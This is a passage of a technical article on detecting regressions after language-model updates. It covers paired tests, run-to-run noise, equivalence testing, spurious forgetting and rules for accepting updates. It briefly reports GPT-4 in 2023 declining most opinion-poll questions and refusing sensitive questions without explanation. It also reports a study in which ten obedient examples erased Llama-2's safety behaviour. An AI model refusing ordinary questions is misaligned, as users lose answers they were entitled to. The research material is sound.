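
| Version | Items that changed | Change in score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, run again | 1.3% | +0.02 points | 0.63 |
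| 8-bit weights and activations | 8.7% | +0.04 points | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention calculations | 9.0% | −0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 points | Below 10⁻¹⁴ |

The second and third rows have almost the same number of changed items, but only the third shows a decline. A rule that allowed falls of up to two points would have passed every version in the table. These p-values are one-sided, so only falls count as evidence. A one-sided test would halve the p-value in the 1,000-question example to about 0.01. Using a one-sided test is legitimate if the team decided before seeing the results to look only for losses.

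Related questions, such as several about the same passage, provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a clustered standard error, which allows for the correlation within each group. Suppose the 1,000 questions belong to 250 passages with four questions each, and the changes within a passage have a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then $1+3\times0.2=1.6$ times as large, and the standard error rises from 1.07 to 1.36 points. The p-value becomes about 0.07, so the same 70 losses and 45 gains are no longer significant at the usual 0.05 level.

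### How many questions a small drop takes

The number of questions a team needs depends on the size of the drop, $\delta$, and on the share of items that change in either direction, $f$. With the same false-alarm rate and chance of detection as in the calculation for safety checks (5% and 80%),

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 f}{\delta^2}.$$

| Items that change | Drop to detect | Questions needed |
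|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 point | 2,350 |
| 11.5% | 1 point | 9,000 |
| 20% | 1 point | 15,700 |
| 11.5% | 2.5 points | 1,440 |

If 11.5% of questions switch between right and wrong, as in the example, a 1,000-question test would detect a real drop of 2.5 points about 64% of the time and a one-point drop only about 15% of the time. Treating the two versions' scores as independent would raise the number of questions needed to detect a one-point drop from 9,000 to about 25,500 per version.

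Before the first update, a team won't know how many items will change, but it can estimate the standard error without that number. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most tests, the standard error of the difference between two models is close to that of a single model's score, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For a score of 80% on 1,000 questions, this is 1.26 points. The actual figure in the example is a little lower, as expected for two versions of the same model.

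Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions whose results are unlikely to change, since they take computing time without affecting the test. They ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro with some randomness in its answers, and 5,604 questions had the same result every time. Removing stable questions nearly halved the question set and kept 86% to 89% of the questions whose results changed in two compressed versions of the model. Removing them is riskier for continual training, which may wipe out an answer that the model used to give every time, because the shortened set would miss that loss.

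### Noise between runs

A model's score can change without any update to the model, even at temperature 0. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can alter the last digits, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. When Kübler and colleagues changed only the software, the number of processors or the type of processor, 2.4% to 2.8% of items changed. On one of the six benchmarks, changing the processor raised the score by 0.53 points.

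Scores vary more between runs at higher temperatures. In a small experiment reported in *LLM regression testing*, Arnob (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the same 150 mathematics problems at temperature 0.7. The scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. Ten of the 45 pairs of runs differed by at least three points, so treating any three-point fall as a regression could easily have produced a false alarm. A paired test produced no false alarms. At temperature 0, the scores of five runs differed by at most 0.67 points, or one problem.

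A model's score can stay almost the same when a test is repeated, even if many of its answers change. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested whether models reject flawed engineering cases, then repeated part of the test without changing the models. In one group of 18 flawed cases, Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but its verdict changed on seven of the 18.

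A team can measure this noise by running the unchanged baseline several times and recording how often it solves each question. Suppose it always solves 700 of the 1,000 questions, never solves 100, and solves the other 200 half the time. Its average score is 80%. Any two runs will differ on about 100 questions, with about 50 losses and 50 gains. An update that produced 70 losses and 45 gains would then show only about 20 more losses than another run of the baseline. The fall in the score could still be real, but it would be wrong to say the model forgot 70 answers.

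Wang calls this variation prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. If $p_x$ is the chance that the model solves question $x$, the variance of a single result is

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_x(p_x)}_{\text{data}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{E}_x[p_x(1-p_x)]}_{\text{prediction}}.$$

It is better to estimate prediction noise from the results for each question than from the spread of the overall scores. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, Wang found that the estimate based on overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the one based on individual questions.

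Running the same questions again cannot reveal data noise. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and never change their answers. Their prediction noise is zero, but another 100 questions could easily reverse their ranking. Data noise matters when the questions stand for a wider ability, such as chemistry, but not when the team cares only about the listed items, such as the ten tasks its customers perform every day. McNemar's test, with one run of each version, allows for both kinds of noise.

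Averaging several runs reduces prediction noise. For HumanEval's 164 programming problems, Wang estimates the smallest difference between two typical models that would be significant:

| Method | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 2–4 points |

McNemar's test requires each result to be either right or wrong, so it doesn't apply to averaged results. The team can instead take the difference between the two versions' average results on each question, and divide the standard deviation of these differences by $\sqrt N$ to get the standard error of the mean difference.

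Averaging repeated runs makes sense when good new questions are hard to write, because it reduces the number of questions needed but takes more computing time. In the example with 200 unstable questions, prediction noise makes up about 0.10 of the paired variance of 0.115, if the updated model is as unstable as the baseline. Averaging ten runs of each version would reduce the paired variance to about 0.025. The team could then detect a one-point drop with about 2,000 questions instead of 9,000, but it would have to generate 20,000 answers from each version instead of 9,000.

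None of these methods accounts for the randomness of training itself, which also affected the safety results of Cao and colleagues. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* retrained two of its models and found that scores for knowledge of recent events, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.015 for one model and fell by 0.012 for the other.

### Testing twenty anchor tasks at once

Testing twenty anchor tasks is less likely to produce a false alarm than testing CapTrack's 52 measures, but the chance of at least one is still 64% if the tests are independent and each uses a threshold of 0.05. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. This lowers the threshold to 0.0025, so the drop in the example, with its p-value of 0.02, is no longer significant.

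Holm's method is somewhat less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. If the smallest of the 20 is 0.02, it is above 0.05/20 = 0.0025, so none of the results is significant. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* applied this method to 40 McNemar tests. It also reported the results for only the 28 comparisons that the plan had fixed in writing before the main test began. Naming the most important tasks in advance reduces the correction without letting the team pick favourable results afterwards.

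Detecting a one-point drop takes about 17,000 questions per task at the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025, compared with 9,000 at the ordinary threshold. When a drop is significant only before correction, a practical next step is to retest that ability with new questions. The second test covers a single hypothesis that the team chose beforehand, so the ordinary threshold applies.

Sometimes the team only needs to know whether the update did damage anywhere. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to answer this with a single p-value. The pooled test adds up the lost and gained items from all the tasks and applies McNemar's test to the totals. The maximum-drop test takes the task with the strongest evidence of a fall and simulates how often the strongest of 20 unchanged tasks would look as bad. Fisher's method combines the p-values $p_i$ of the $T$ separate tasks into

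$$\chi^2=-2\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p_i,$$

which becomes large when several tasks each show some evidence of a fall.

The best test depends on how the damage is spread across tasks. Suppose each of 20 tasks has 60 losses and 50 gains. No task is significant alone, since each has a p-value of about 0.34, but the pooled totals of 1,200 losses and 1,000 gains give $z\approx4.3$, which is very strong evidence of a drop. Now suppose one task has 70 losses and 45 gains while the other 19 have 50 of each. The pooled $z$ is only 0.56, because the balanced tasks add noise and no signal. The maximum-drop test suits this case better, but its p-value is about 0.2, so the evidence is still weak. Kübler and colleagues raise an alarm if any of the three tests falls below the threshold, which can make false alarms up to three times as likely as with a single test.

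### Why "no significant drop" is not "no drop"

A small test can miss a large loss. Suppose that, after further training, a model fails 12 items on a 100-item test that it used to pass and passes 8 that it used to fail. The p-value is about 0.37, so the four-point drop is not significant, but the 95% interval runs from a gain of about 5 points to a loss of about 13. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) warns against taking such a result as evidence that two models are equivalent, because a small enough test will not detect anything.

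To show that a change is small, the team has to use an equivalence test, which assumes the change is large unless the data show otherwise. The team first chooses a margin, the largest change it would regard as unimportant. It then runs two tests, one to check whether the data rule out a fall as large as the margin and the other to check whether they rule out a rise that large. If each test uses a 5% threshold, passing both is the same as having a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely inside the margin.

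In the 1,000-question example, the 90% interval for the fall is 0.7 to 4.3 points, so the result passes an equivalence test with a margin of five points but fails with a margin of three. A change can therefore be statistically significant and still pass. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares how models solve puzzles in English and Korean, found this for four models. McNemar's test detected a difference between the languages, but the largest difference was 4.8 points and the margin was ten. A claim of equivalence means little unless the report states the margin, which sets how large a difference can still count as equivalent.

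A narrower margin requires more questions. If 11.5% of items switch between right and wrong and the true difference in accuracy is zero, a team needs about 9,900 questions for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within one percentage point. If it only needs to rule out a loss of more than one point, it can skip the test for a rise and use about 7,100.

*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* used an equivalence test to support its claim that training on newer text preserves general abilities. It tested the average score over thirteen tasks, with a margin of one percentage point (0.01). The 90% interval for the change was −0.001 to +0.007, so the average passed. But on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, some models lost more than two points, and the worst lost six. If the other tasks stayed the same, a six-point fall on one task would lower the average by less than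 half a point, and it would take a 13-point fall to use up the whole margin. The result supports the claim about the average, but a team that needs commonsense reasoning would have to run a separate equivalence test on that task.

### False alarms from testing repeatedly

Even one anchor task will produce false alarms if the team tests often enough. With a threshold of 0.05 and independent tests, twelve monthly updates that change nothing have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. False alarms also become more likely if the team adds questions in batches, checks the p-value after each batch, and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05. The chance of a false alarm is about 14% with five equal batches and about 25% with 20, because the p-value fluctuates as results come in and each check is another opportunity for it to fall below 0.05.

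A team can avoid this by fixing the number of questions in advance and testing once. If it needs to test earlier as well, it can divide the significance threshold by the planned number of tests, or use a method that stays valid however often it tests, such as the betting test that Li used to monitor graders.

Repeating a test only when the result is unwelcome causes the opposite error. Suppose each run has an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. If the team runs the test up to three times and accepts the update at the first pass, it will miss the drop 49% of the time, assuming the runs are independent. The team should decide beforehand how many runs to do and use all of them.

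The choice of baseline can also create false alarms. If a team relies on one run of the baseline and that run happened to score a point too high, every later version will look a point worse by comparison. Comparing each new version with the best earlier score, as Chaudhry and colleagues' forgetting measure does, increases this error. If ten equally good versions have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the highest will be about 1.5 points above their true level on average, so the next version will seem to have dropped by about that much even if it is just as good. The team can largely prevent this by rerunning the chosen baseline several times and averaging only the new runs.

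## Finding out what a drop means

A significant fall in a score establishes that the updated model does worse on an anchor task, but not why. In the 1,000-question example, the model lost 70 items, and any of them could have one of these causes:

| Cause | Example of a lost item |
|---|---|
| The knowledge or skill is gone | The model can't give a person's birthday, however anyone asks |
| The prompt no longer brings it out | The model solves a problem only if told to show its working |
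| The answer format changed | The answer is right, but the scoring program can't read it |
| The default behaviour changed | The model declines to answer, or says "no" whenever it is unsure |
| The old answer is no longer right | The model names the new prime minister, and the answer key has the old one |

A drop can also come from a fault outside the model. *SEAGym* (2026) studies agents that improve by rewriting the software around the model, such as its tools and the code that passes messages to it. The paper runs every saved version of an agent on the same 80 tasks. One version failed so many tasks that it seemed to have forgotten how to do them, but the cause was a change that had broken the way the software assembled messages.

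### The prime numbers of 2023

The best-known mistake of this kind concerns the 2023 study of ChatGPT by Chen and colleagues. For the first version, from that July, they asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The press covered the result, including Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

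Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on such a test and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, although neither can do the task. Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers, leaving out any with a factor below 30 so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. The March GPT-4 nearly always called them prime and the June version nearly always called them composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. Even when a model listed the possible divisors, it usually answered without dividing by them.

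The later version of the study used 1,000 numbers, half of them prime. If the primes were the same 500 as before, the accuracy on the composites follows by subtraction:

| Model | Primes | Composites (calculated) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 7.4% | 91.8% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |

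The June figures are consistent with the critique, but the March GPT-4 apparently called only about 30% of the composites prime, so it was doing more than guessing. It may have recognised easy composites, such as even numbers, which Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded. If GPT-4 had only switched from always answering "prime" to always answering "composite", it would have scored 50% on the balanced test both times, but its score fell by 33 points. The changed default therefore explains much of the original collapse but probably not everything that changed.

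Another of the study's tests suggests that the June version of GPT-4 had largely stopped benefiting from an instruction that used to help it. The models had to count "happy" numbers, which eventually reach 1 when you repeatedly replace the number with the sum of its squared digits. When the prompt asked for step-by-step working, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. Without that request, it rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that there was no evidence the model had lost a capability, and that slightly different prompts were needed to bring it out.

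### Facts that survive a collapse

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) built a case where they could check what a model still had stored, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with GPT-4. They invented people with randomly chosen birthdays, birth cities, universities, majors and employers, and trained a small model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 of them. Next they trained it to answer questions about people in those biographies, which taught it the question format but no new facts. Finally they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people.

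Within the first 150 of 62,500 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in the training, retrained each copy on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Because the attributes were random, the first half contained almost no information about the answers in the second. Copies from the first 150 steps still answered nearly all of the test questions correctly, and the copy from the end of training got 96%. The researchers call this spurious forgetting. The score falls although the facts are still in the weights, and training on other facts in the same format restores it.

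The early steps mostly reversed what the model had learned about answering questions. During these steps, the changes that helped with the new people were the opposite of those that helped with the old ones. Later steps moved the weights in almost perpendicular directions, especially in the layers nearest the input. Freezing some of these layers raised the final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. Mixing in 20% of the old data raised it to 77%, so freezing prevented only part of the loss.

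This is strong evidence that a score can collapse while the facts survive, at least in a small model with made-up facts. It doesn't show that a user could have reached those facts with a better prompt. The retraining was also longer than "one pass over half the old data" suggests, since that half contained well over 100,000 questions. Zheng and colleagues measured the collapse by the probability of the correct first token, and the recovery by whether the whole answer was right. The second measure is stricter, so the switch can't have created the recovery, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The effect was also weak when each new task covered only 20 or 200 people.

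Their safety experiment needed far fewer examples. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples of complete obedience lowered its safety score on a set of harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then raised the score to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the original safety training had survived. A model can't guess a stranger's birthday, but ten refusals might be enough to teach a model with no safety training to refuse. The score also covered only harmful requests, so it couldn't show whether the model had started refusing harmless ones.

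### When hidden knowledge starts to disappear

Knowledge that survives an initial drop in performance may still be lost later. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small model on English and French and then on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before the hundredth step, but its internal activity began to lose the difference between real French sentences and the same words shuffled only after about 100 steps. If the researchers put French back into the training before that point, the model recovered it at once, but after that point it relearned French much less readily.

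The two stages also depend differently on the learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of each training step. While the model is learning to avoid French, the steps all push the same way, so after $t$ steps the weights have moved a distance proportional to $\eta t$. Later, the push is mostly random noise from the choice of examples, and the distance grows only as $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move the weights by a distance $D$ is then

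$$t_{\text{suppressed}}\propto\frac{D}{\eta},\qquad t_{\text{eroded}}\propto\left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2.$$

Halving the learning rate doubles the time before the behaviour disappears but quadruples the time before the knowledge behind it erodes. Luo and colleagues confirmed both relationships in models trained on an artificial grammar. In Qwen2.5-Coder models, which they trained to favour particular code formatting, the loss of behaviour and the erosion of knowledge were separate stages only in some cases.

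Continuing the new training sometimes reverses a collapse in recall. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained the billion-weight model OLMo 2 on facts about invented people. Its recall of old facts collapsed when it had learned almost none of the new ones, recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. When the new facts were about the makers of real products, recall of the old facts never recovered.

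Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to a shift that all the old facts share. Early training pushes all the model's internal states towards the new answers, which hides the old answers but keeps most of the differences between them. An invented name gives no clue to the person's employer, so the model eventually has to learn each fact separately, and the shared shift interferes with this and shrinks. A type of product hints at the type of manufacturer, so the shift stays useful and persists. When they removed a single direction from each weight matrix's update, most of the old facts came back in both cases. The slow decline that remained came from changes to individual facts, and this is the only part they call catastrophic. They tested only one pretrained model, and the two kinds of facts differed in other ways.

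A team that tests a checkpoint during such a collapse could reject a model that would have recovered with more training. But the team can't assume that the model will recover, or that a loss lasting to the end of training is permanent.

### Losses that come and go

The same dispute arose over evolution strategies. This training method makes random changes to copies of a model, scores the copies, and moves the model's weights towards the changes that scored best. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reported that the method steadily damaged earlier skills and moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO did.

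In *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) tracked more of the earlier tasks throughout training. While a 3-billion-weight Qwen model learned an arithmetic game called Countdown, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, fell by eight points over the first 300 rounds but returned to its original level by the last round. Accuracy on a logic test rose at first and then returned to where it had started. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore describe the changes as drift that often reverses. They also found that GRPO can cause forgetting too, since training with it on the logic test badly damaged the model's performance on school mathematics.

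The recovery was not dependable, however. Over three runs with 30 copies per round, the final change on HellaSwag averaged −8.2 points, with a standard deviation of 9.0. Using more copies helped:

| Copies per round | Final change on HellaSwag | Average change on six earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −8.2 points | −5.2 points |
| 128 | +0.5 points | −0.6 points |
| 256 | +0.1 points | +0.3 points |

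Schweighofer and colleagues attribute the drift to a random walk. Many changes to the weights don't affect performance on Countdown, so training doesn't constrain them. In their random-walk model, the expected squared distance from the starting weights is proportional to the number of rounds divided by the number of copies, so four times as many copies would halve the typical distance. A random walk doesn't tend to restore old skills, so a team that sees a loss halfway through training can't count on more rounds to repair it.

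### Working through the lost items

A team can narrow down the cause of a drop in five steps, starting with the one that takes the least effort. It should test each change on both the baseline and the updated model, because a better prompt or scoring program may raise both scores.

The team also has to allow for items that the model lost by chance. In the earlier example with 200 unstable questions, about 50 of the 70 lost items were lost by chance, and the updated model would solve about 25 of those on a second run with nothing changed. A new prompt that recovers 25 lost items may therefore have had no effect. To check, the team needs to rerun the old prompt too and compare how many lost items each prompt recovers.

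The first step is to read a random sample of lost items alongside the baseline's answers. Thirty items are usually enough to start, because a sample that size has only a 4% chance of missing a cause behind a tenth of the losses. The reader can separate wrong answers from refusals, unreadable answers and correct answers that the key marks wrong. Doubtful keys need checking against a current source. Reading some gained items also helps, since a model that has started to favour "no" will lose "yes" items and gain "no" items.

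If many answers are right but unreadable, the next step is to repair the answer extraction and rescore the saved answers of both versions. Chen and colleagues did this for 50 easy programming problems. GPT-4's pass rate had fallen from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. When they removed everything except the code, the pass rate instead rose between versions, from 52% to 70%. When a repair closes the gap like this, the model still has the skill. In this case, GPT-4 had become worse at following the instruction to give only code, which still matters if another program has to run the output.

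The third step is to try other prompts. The team can reword the question, ask the model to show its working, or add a few worked examples that don't contain the test answers. If the updated model then catches up with the baseline, it still has the ability, but the old prompt no longer brings it out. If it stays behind, the ability may be gone, or the team may not have found a prompt that works.

The team can test related items to find out how far the damage extends. For the prime-number test, it would add composites, including hard ones. For a lost fact, it could ask about the same fact in different words and about similar facts. For a failure at long multiplication, it could test single-digit products and addition separately. If the model gets worse on items with one answer and correspondingly better on items with the opposite answer, that suggests its default answer has changed. A loss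 across many related items suggests wider damage to the skill than a loss that appears only with the original wording.

The last step is to retrain a copy of the updated model briefly on a few old examples and test it repeatedly on others. For arbitrary facts, a quick return on facts that were not in the retraining is good evidence that the model still had them. For skills, the retraining could be teaching the skill again, so the team needs to compare the speed with that of a similar model that never had it. Psychologists have measured memory this way since Hermann Ebbinghaus in 1885, using the share of the original effort that relearning saves:

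$$\text{savings}=1-\frac{\text{steps to relearn}}{\text{steps to learn the first time}}.$$

If the comparison model needs 1,000 steps to reach the old score and the updated model needs 50, the savings are 95%, and most of the skill was probably still there. Savings near zero suggest it was gone. A score that jumps quickly and then levels off well below the baseline suggests that some of the knowledge was hidden and some was lost. The team should retrain a copy of the baseline in the same way, in case the extra examples raise any model's score.

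### Whether lost access counts as forgetting

Zheng and colleagues call a loss spurious if further training can reverse it without reteaching the old knowledge. Psychologists similarly distinguish what is stored in memory from what a person can retrieve, a distinction Palit and colleagues trace to a 1966 study by Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone. The argument for using "forgetting" only for the loss of stored knowledge is that a team might otherwise reteach something the model still has.

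The distinction is clearest for random facts. For a skill such as arithmetic, it is hard to find training data that could restore it without also teaching some of it. The distinction also makes little difference to the person using the model. Narayanan and Kapoor, who insist on separating capability from behaviour, concede that a change in either can break a working product, and that users get little comfort from hearing that the ability still exists. Anchor-task regression has to count both kinds of loss, because both lower the score on the same prompt. The cause matters when the team chooses a remedy:

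| Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Changed format | Repair the program that reads the answers, or train on examples of the required format |
| Lost access | Change the prompt, or retrain briefly on old examples |
| Changed default | Train on examples that call for each of the possible answers |
| Lost knowledge or skill | Go back to the baseline and repeat the update with old data mixed in |
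| Outdated answer key | Correct the key and rescore both versions |

A developer can also add a correction without changing the model's weights. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small network that adjusts the model's last internal states on general questions and stays mostly inactive on the subject of the update. In the main test, the corrected models reached 93.4% of the original models' average score on general tasks and 99.5% of the tuned models' average score on the subjects of their tuning. This doesn't prove that the tuned models still had every ability, because the researchers used labelled general examples to develop the correction.

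When a developer wants the model to lose knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, the bad outcome is that the knowledge is only hidden. Luo and colleagues warn that suppressing a behaviour doesn't remove what supports it. The retraining test works here too, but here, if the knowledge returns quickly, the removal has failed.

Other drops come from changes the developer may have wanted. In the ChatGPT study, GPT-4 answered 97.6% of 1,506 opinion-poll questions in March and 22.1% in June, often replying that a question was subjective. To avoid arguing afterwards about whether a drop was intended, a developer can write down before training which anchor tasks the update should change and in which direction, and then treat any other drop as damage until someone explains it.

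An intended change can also make related behavior worse. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, which was probably the aim. But its typical reply also shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, and it often no longer explained why it refused. Counting only refusals would have missed the lost explanations.

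## Deciding whether to accept an update

Once a team knows which scores fell and why, it has to choose between releasing the updated model and keeping the old one. Hardly any update improves everything, so releasing one usually means accepting some loss. It is safer to set a rule for how much loss is acceptable before seeing the results, because after putting effort into training, the team will be tempted to accept whatever loss it finds.

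### A rule with three settings

Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, study rules that check each update in two ways. The average score has to rise by at least a required gain, and no category of tasks may fall below its baseline by more than the tolerance. With $K$ categories, an update passes if

$$\frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}\left(\hat s_c^{\text{new}}-\hat s_c^{\text{previous}}\right)\ge\tau\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat s_c^{\text{new}}\ge b_c-\eta\ \text{ for every category } c,$$

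where $\hat s_c$ is the measured score on category $c$, $\tau$ is the required gain, $\eta$ is the tolerance and $b_c$ is the baseline score. A category corresponds to an anchor task here. The average is always compared with the previous version, but the team can take $b_c$ from the previous version, from the starting version, or from the best score that any version has reached on that category.

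Suppose the required gain is one point, the tolerance is two points, and the scores are as follows:

| Task | Starting version | Previous version | Best so far | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60 | 66 | 66 | 72 |
| Mathematics | 70 | 72 | 74 | 71 |
| French | 79 | 79 | 79 | 78 |

The average rises by 1.3 points over the previous version, which is enough. The mathematics score is one point below the previous version's and one point above the starting version's, so the update passes with either as the baseline. The score is also three points below its best, so the update fails if the team uses the best score as the baseline.

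The team also has to decide what to do when a result is uncertain. In the earlier 1,000-question example, the score fell by 2.5 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.7 to 4.3. With a tolerance of three points, the update passes if the team looks only at the measured fall, but fails if the team requires evidence that the true fall is below three points. Under the first policy, an update whose true fall exactly equals the tolerance passes about half the time. The second policy is better for abilities that users depend on heavily, but it needs many more questions.

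Tolerances can differ between tasks. A translation service might accept a three-point drop in coding scores but only a half-point drop in French. Safety checks need their own fixed limits, and a confirmed severe failure should stop the update regardless of the average scores.

### How small losses add up

If the team compares each new model only with the previous version, a tolerance limits the loss from each update but not the total loss. With a two-point tolerance, an anchor-task score can fall from 80% to 78%, then to 76%, and reach 56% after twelve updates, even though every check passed. If the team compared each new model with the starting version instead, the second update would fail, because 76% is four points below the starting score.

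The average can rise with every update even while one ability declines. Hamm and Zhang construct a sequence of updates to two abilities that start at 50% and 10%, assuming exact measurement, a tolerance of two points and a required gain of half a point. The first six updates raise the first ability to 80%. Each of the next 25 lowers it by 1.9 points and raises the second by 3.5, so the average rises by 0.8 points each time.

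| Baseline | Harmful updates that pass | First ability at the end | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 25 of 25 | 32.5% | 65.0% |
| Starting version | 16 of 25 | 49.6% | 57.8% |
| Best so far | 1 of 25 | 78.1% | 45.8% |

The previous-version baseline produced the highest average, so it may suit a team that cares only about overall performance. It is a poor choice if users need the first ability.

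A high required gain limits how much loss can accumulate, because the average can't rise above 100%. If the average starts at 50% and each update must add five points, at most ten updates can pass. With a two-point tolerance, no ability can lose more than 20 points in total. If the required gain is only half a point, up to 100 updates can pass, and the limit is no longer useful.

The baseline for judging an update can be the starting version's score or the best score so far. Suppose an early update raises coding from 60% to 75%, and customers begin to rely on the better model. If the baseline is the starting version's score and the tolerance is two points, a later update could lower coding from 75% to 58% and still pass. Hamm and Zhang recommend the starting version's score for abilities that have to stay at their original level, and the best score for abilities whose gains have to last.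 A best score can be high by luck, so in their experiments they set the baseline one standard error below the measured score.

A team that does not want to compare every future model with one that is several years old can move the fixed baseline forward on a schedule, for example once a year. Each move permits another loss of up to the tolerance, but one such allowance a year is much less than one per update. The team should keep the original version so that it can still measure the total change. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that developers of AI systems that modify themselves need evidence about successive versions as well as individual updates.

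### Why a fixed baseline limits the total loss

Measured scores contain errors, so even a fixed baseline can't hold the true loss to exactly the tolerance. Hamm and Zhang prove that the true loss can't exceed the tolerance plus twice the estimation error, however many updates the team accepts. Let $s_c$ be the true score, and suppose that no measured score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. With the starting version as the baseline,

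$$s_c^{\text{new}}\ \ge\ \hat s_c^{\text{new}}-\varepsilon\ \ge\ \hat s_c^{\text{start}}-\eta-\varepsilon\ \ge\ s_c^{\text{start}}-\eta-2\varepsilon .$$

The first step allows for an error in the new model's score, the second applies the rule, and the third allows for an error in the starting score. The same steps apply to every update, because the starting score never changes. The argument is almost identical for the best-so-far baseline, because that baseline can only rise.

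An accepted update can lose as much as the tolerance plus twice the maximum measurement error. Suppose the tolerance is two points and each measurement can be off by up to five points. The starting model's true score is 80%, but its measured score is 75%, so a new model needs a measured score of at least 73%. A model with a true score of 68% and a measured score of 73% passes, even though the true loss is 12 points.

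The size of the error depends mainly on the number of items. If the team draws $n$ new items per category and scores $m$ models on them, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every score is within

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2Km/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. The logarithm allows for the number of scores that could be wrong.

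The required gain must also allow for error. The error in the average is smaller because the average draws on all the categories and both models answer the same items. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured gain is within $\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/(Kn)}$ of the true gain. If the required gain is larger than this bound, an update that passes is a real improvement in the average. The next table gives both quantities for six categories, two models and a 1% chance of error per decision.

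| Items per category | Estimation error for one category | Largest true loss with a two-point tolerance | Required gain needed to rule out a false improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.2 points | 14.5 points | 4.2 points |
| 5,000 | 2.8 points | 7.6 points | 1.9 points |
| 20,000 | 1.4 points | 4.8 points | 0.9 points |

Even 6,000 items in total give a weak guarantee. With 1,000 items per category and a two-point tolerance, the theorem allows a true loss of more than 14 points. Twelve decisions, each with a 1% chance of error, could together have a 12% chance of at least one error. Keeping this combined chance at 1% raises the estimation error only slightly, from 6.2 to 7.2 points.

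Real errors are usually much smaller than these limits, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for how much the scores actually vary and the limits cover every category at once. The standard error of an 80% score on 1,000 items is about 1.3 points, roughly a fifth of the 6.2 in the table. The limits hold only if the grader stays the same and the items are independent, conditions that a team may not meet. A team that reuses its items also needs a larger allowance for error.

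### The rule in simulations

Hamm and Zhang tested the rules on simulated systems with six abilities, whose true scores they knew. Each run had 300 proposed updates, random changes that could help some abilities and hurt others. The tolerance was five points.

The guarantees held when the required gain was high enough for the theorems to apply. Across all the rules, 608,743 updates passed and none lowered the true average. With 20,000 items per category and the starting version as the baseline, no ability fell more than seven points below its starting level. With the best-so-far baseline, none fell more than six points below its best level. With the previous version as the baseline, the largest fall below the starting level was 50 points.

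This protection gave up much of the possible improvement when categories had few items. With 100 items per category, an update needed a gain of 19 points to pass, and only one did in 18,000 runs. With the starting version as the baseline and moderate conflict between abilities, the rule achieved 42% of the improvement possible with perfect measurement with 1,200 items per category, and 86% with 20,000.

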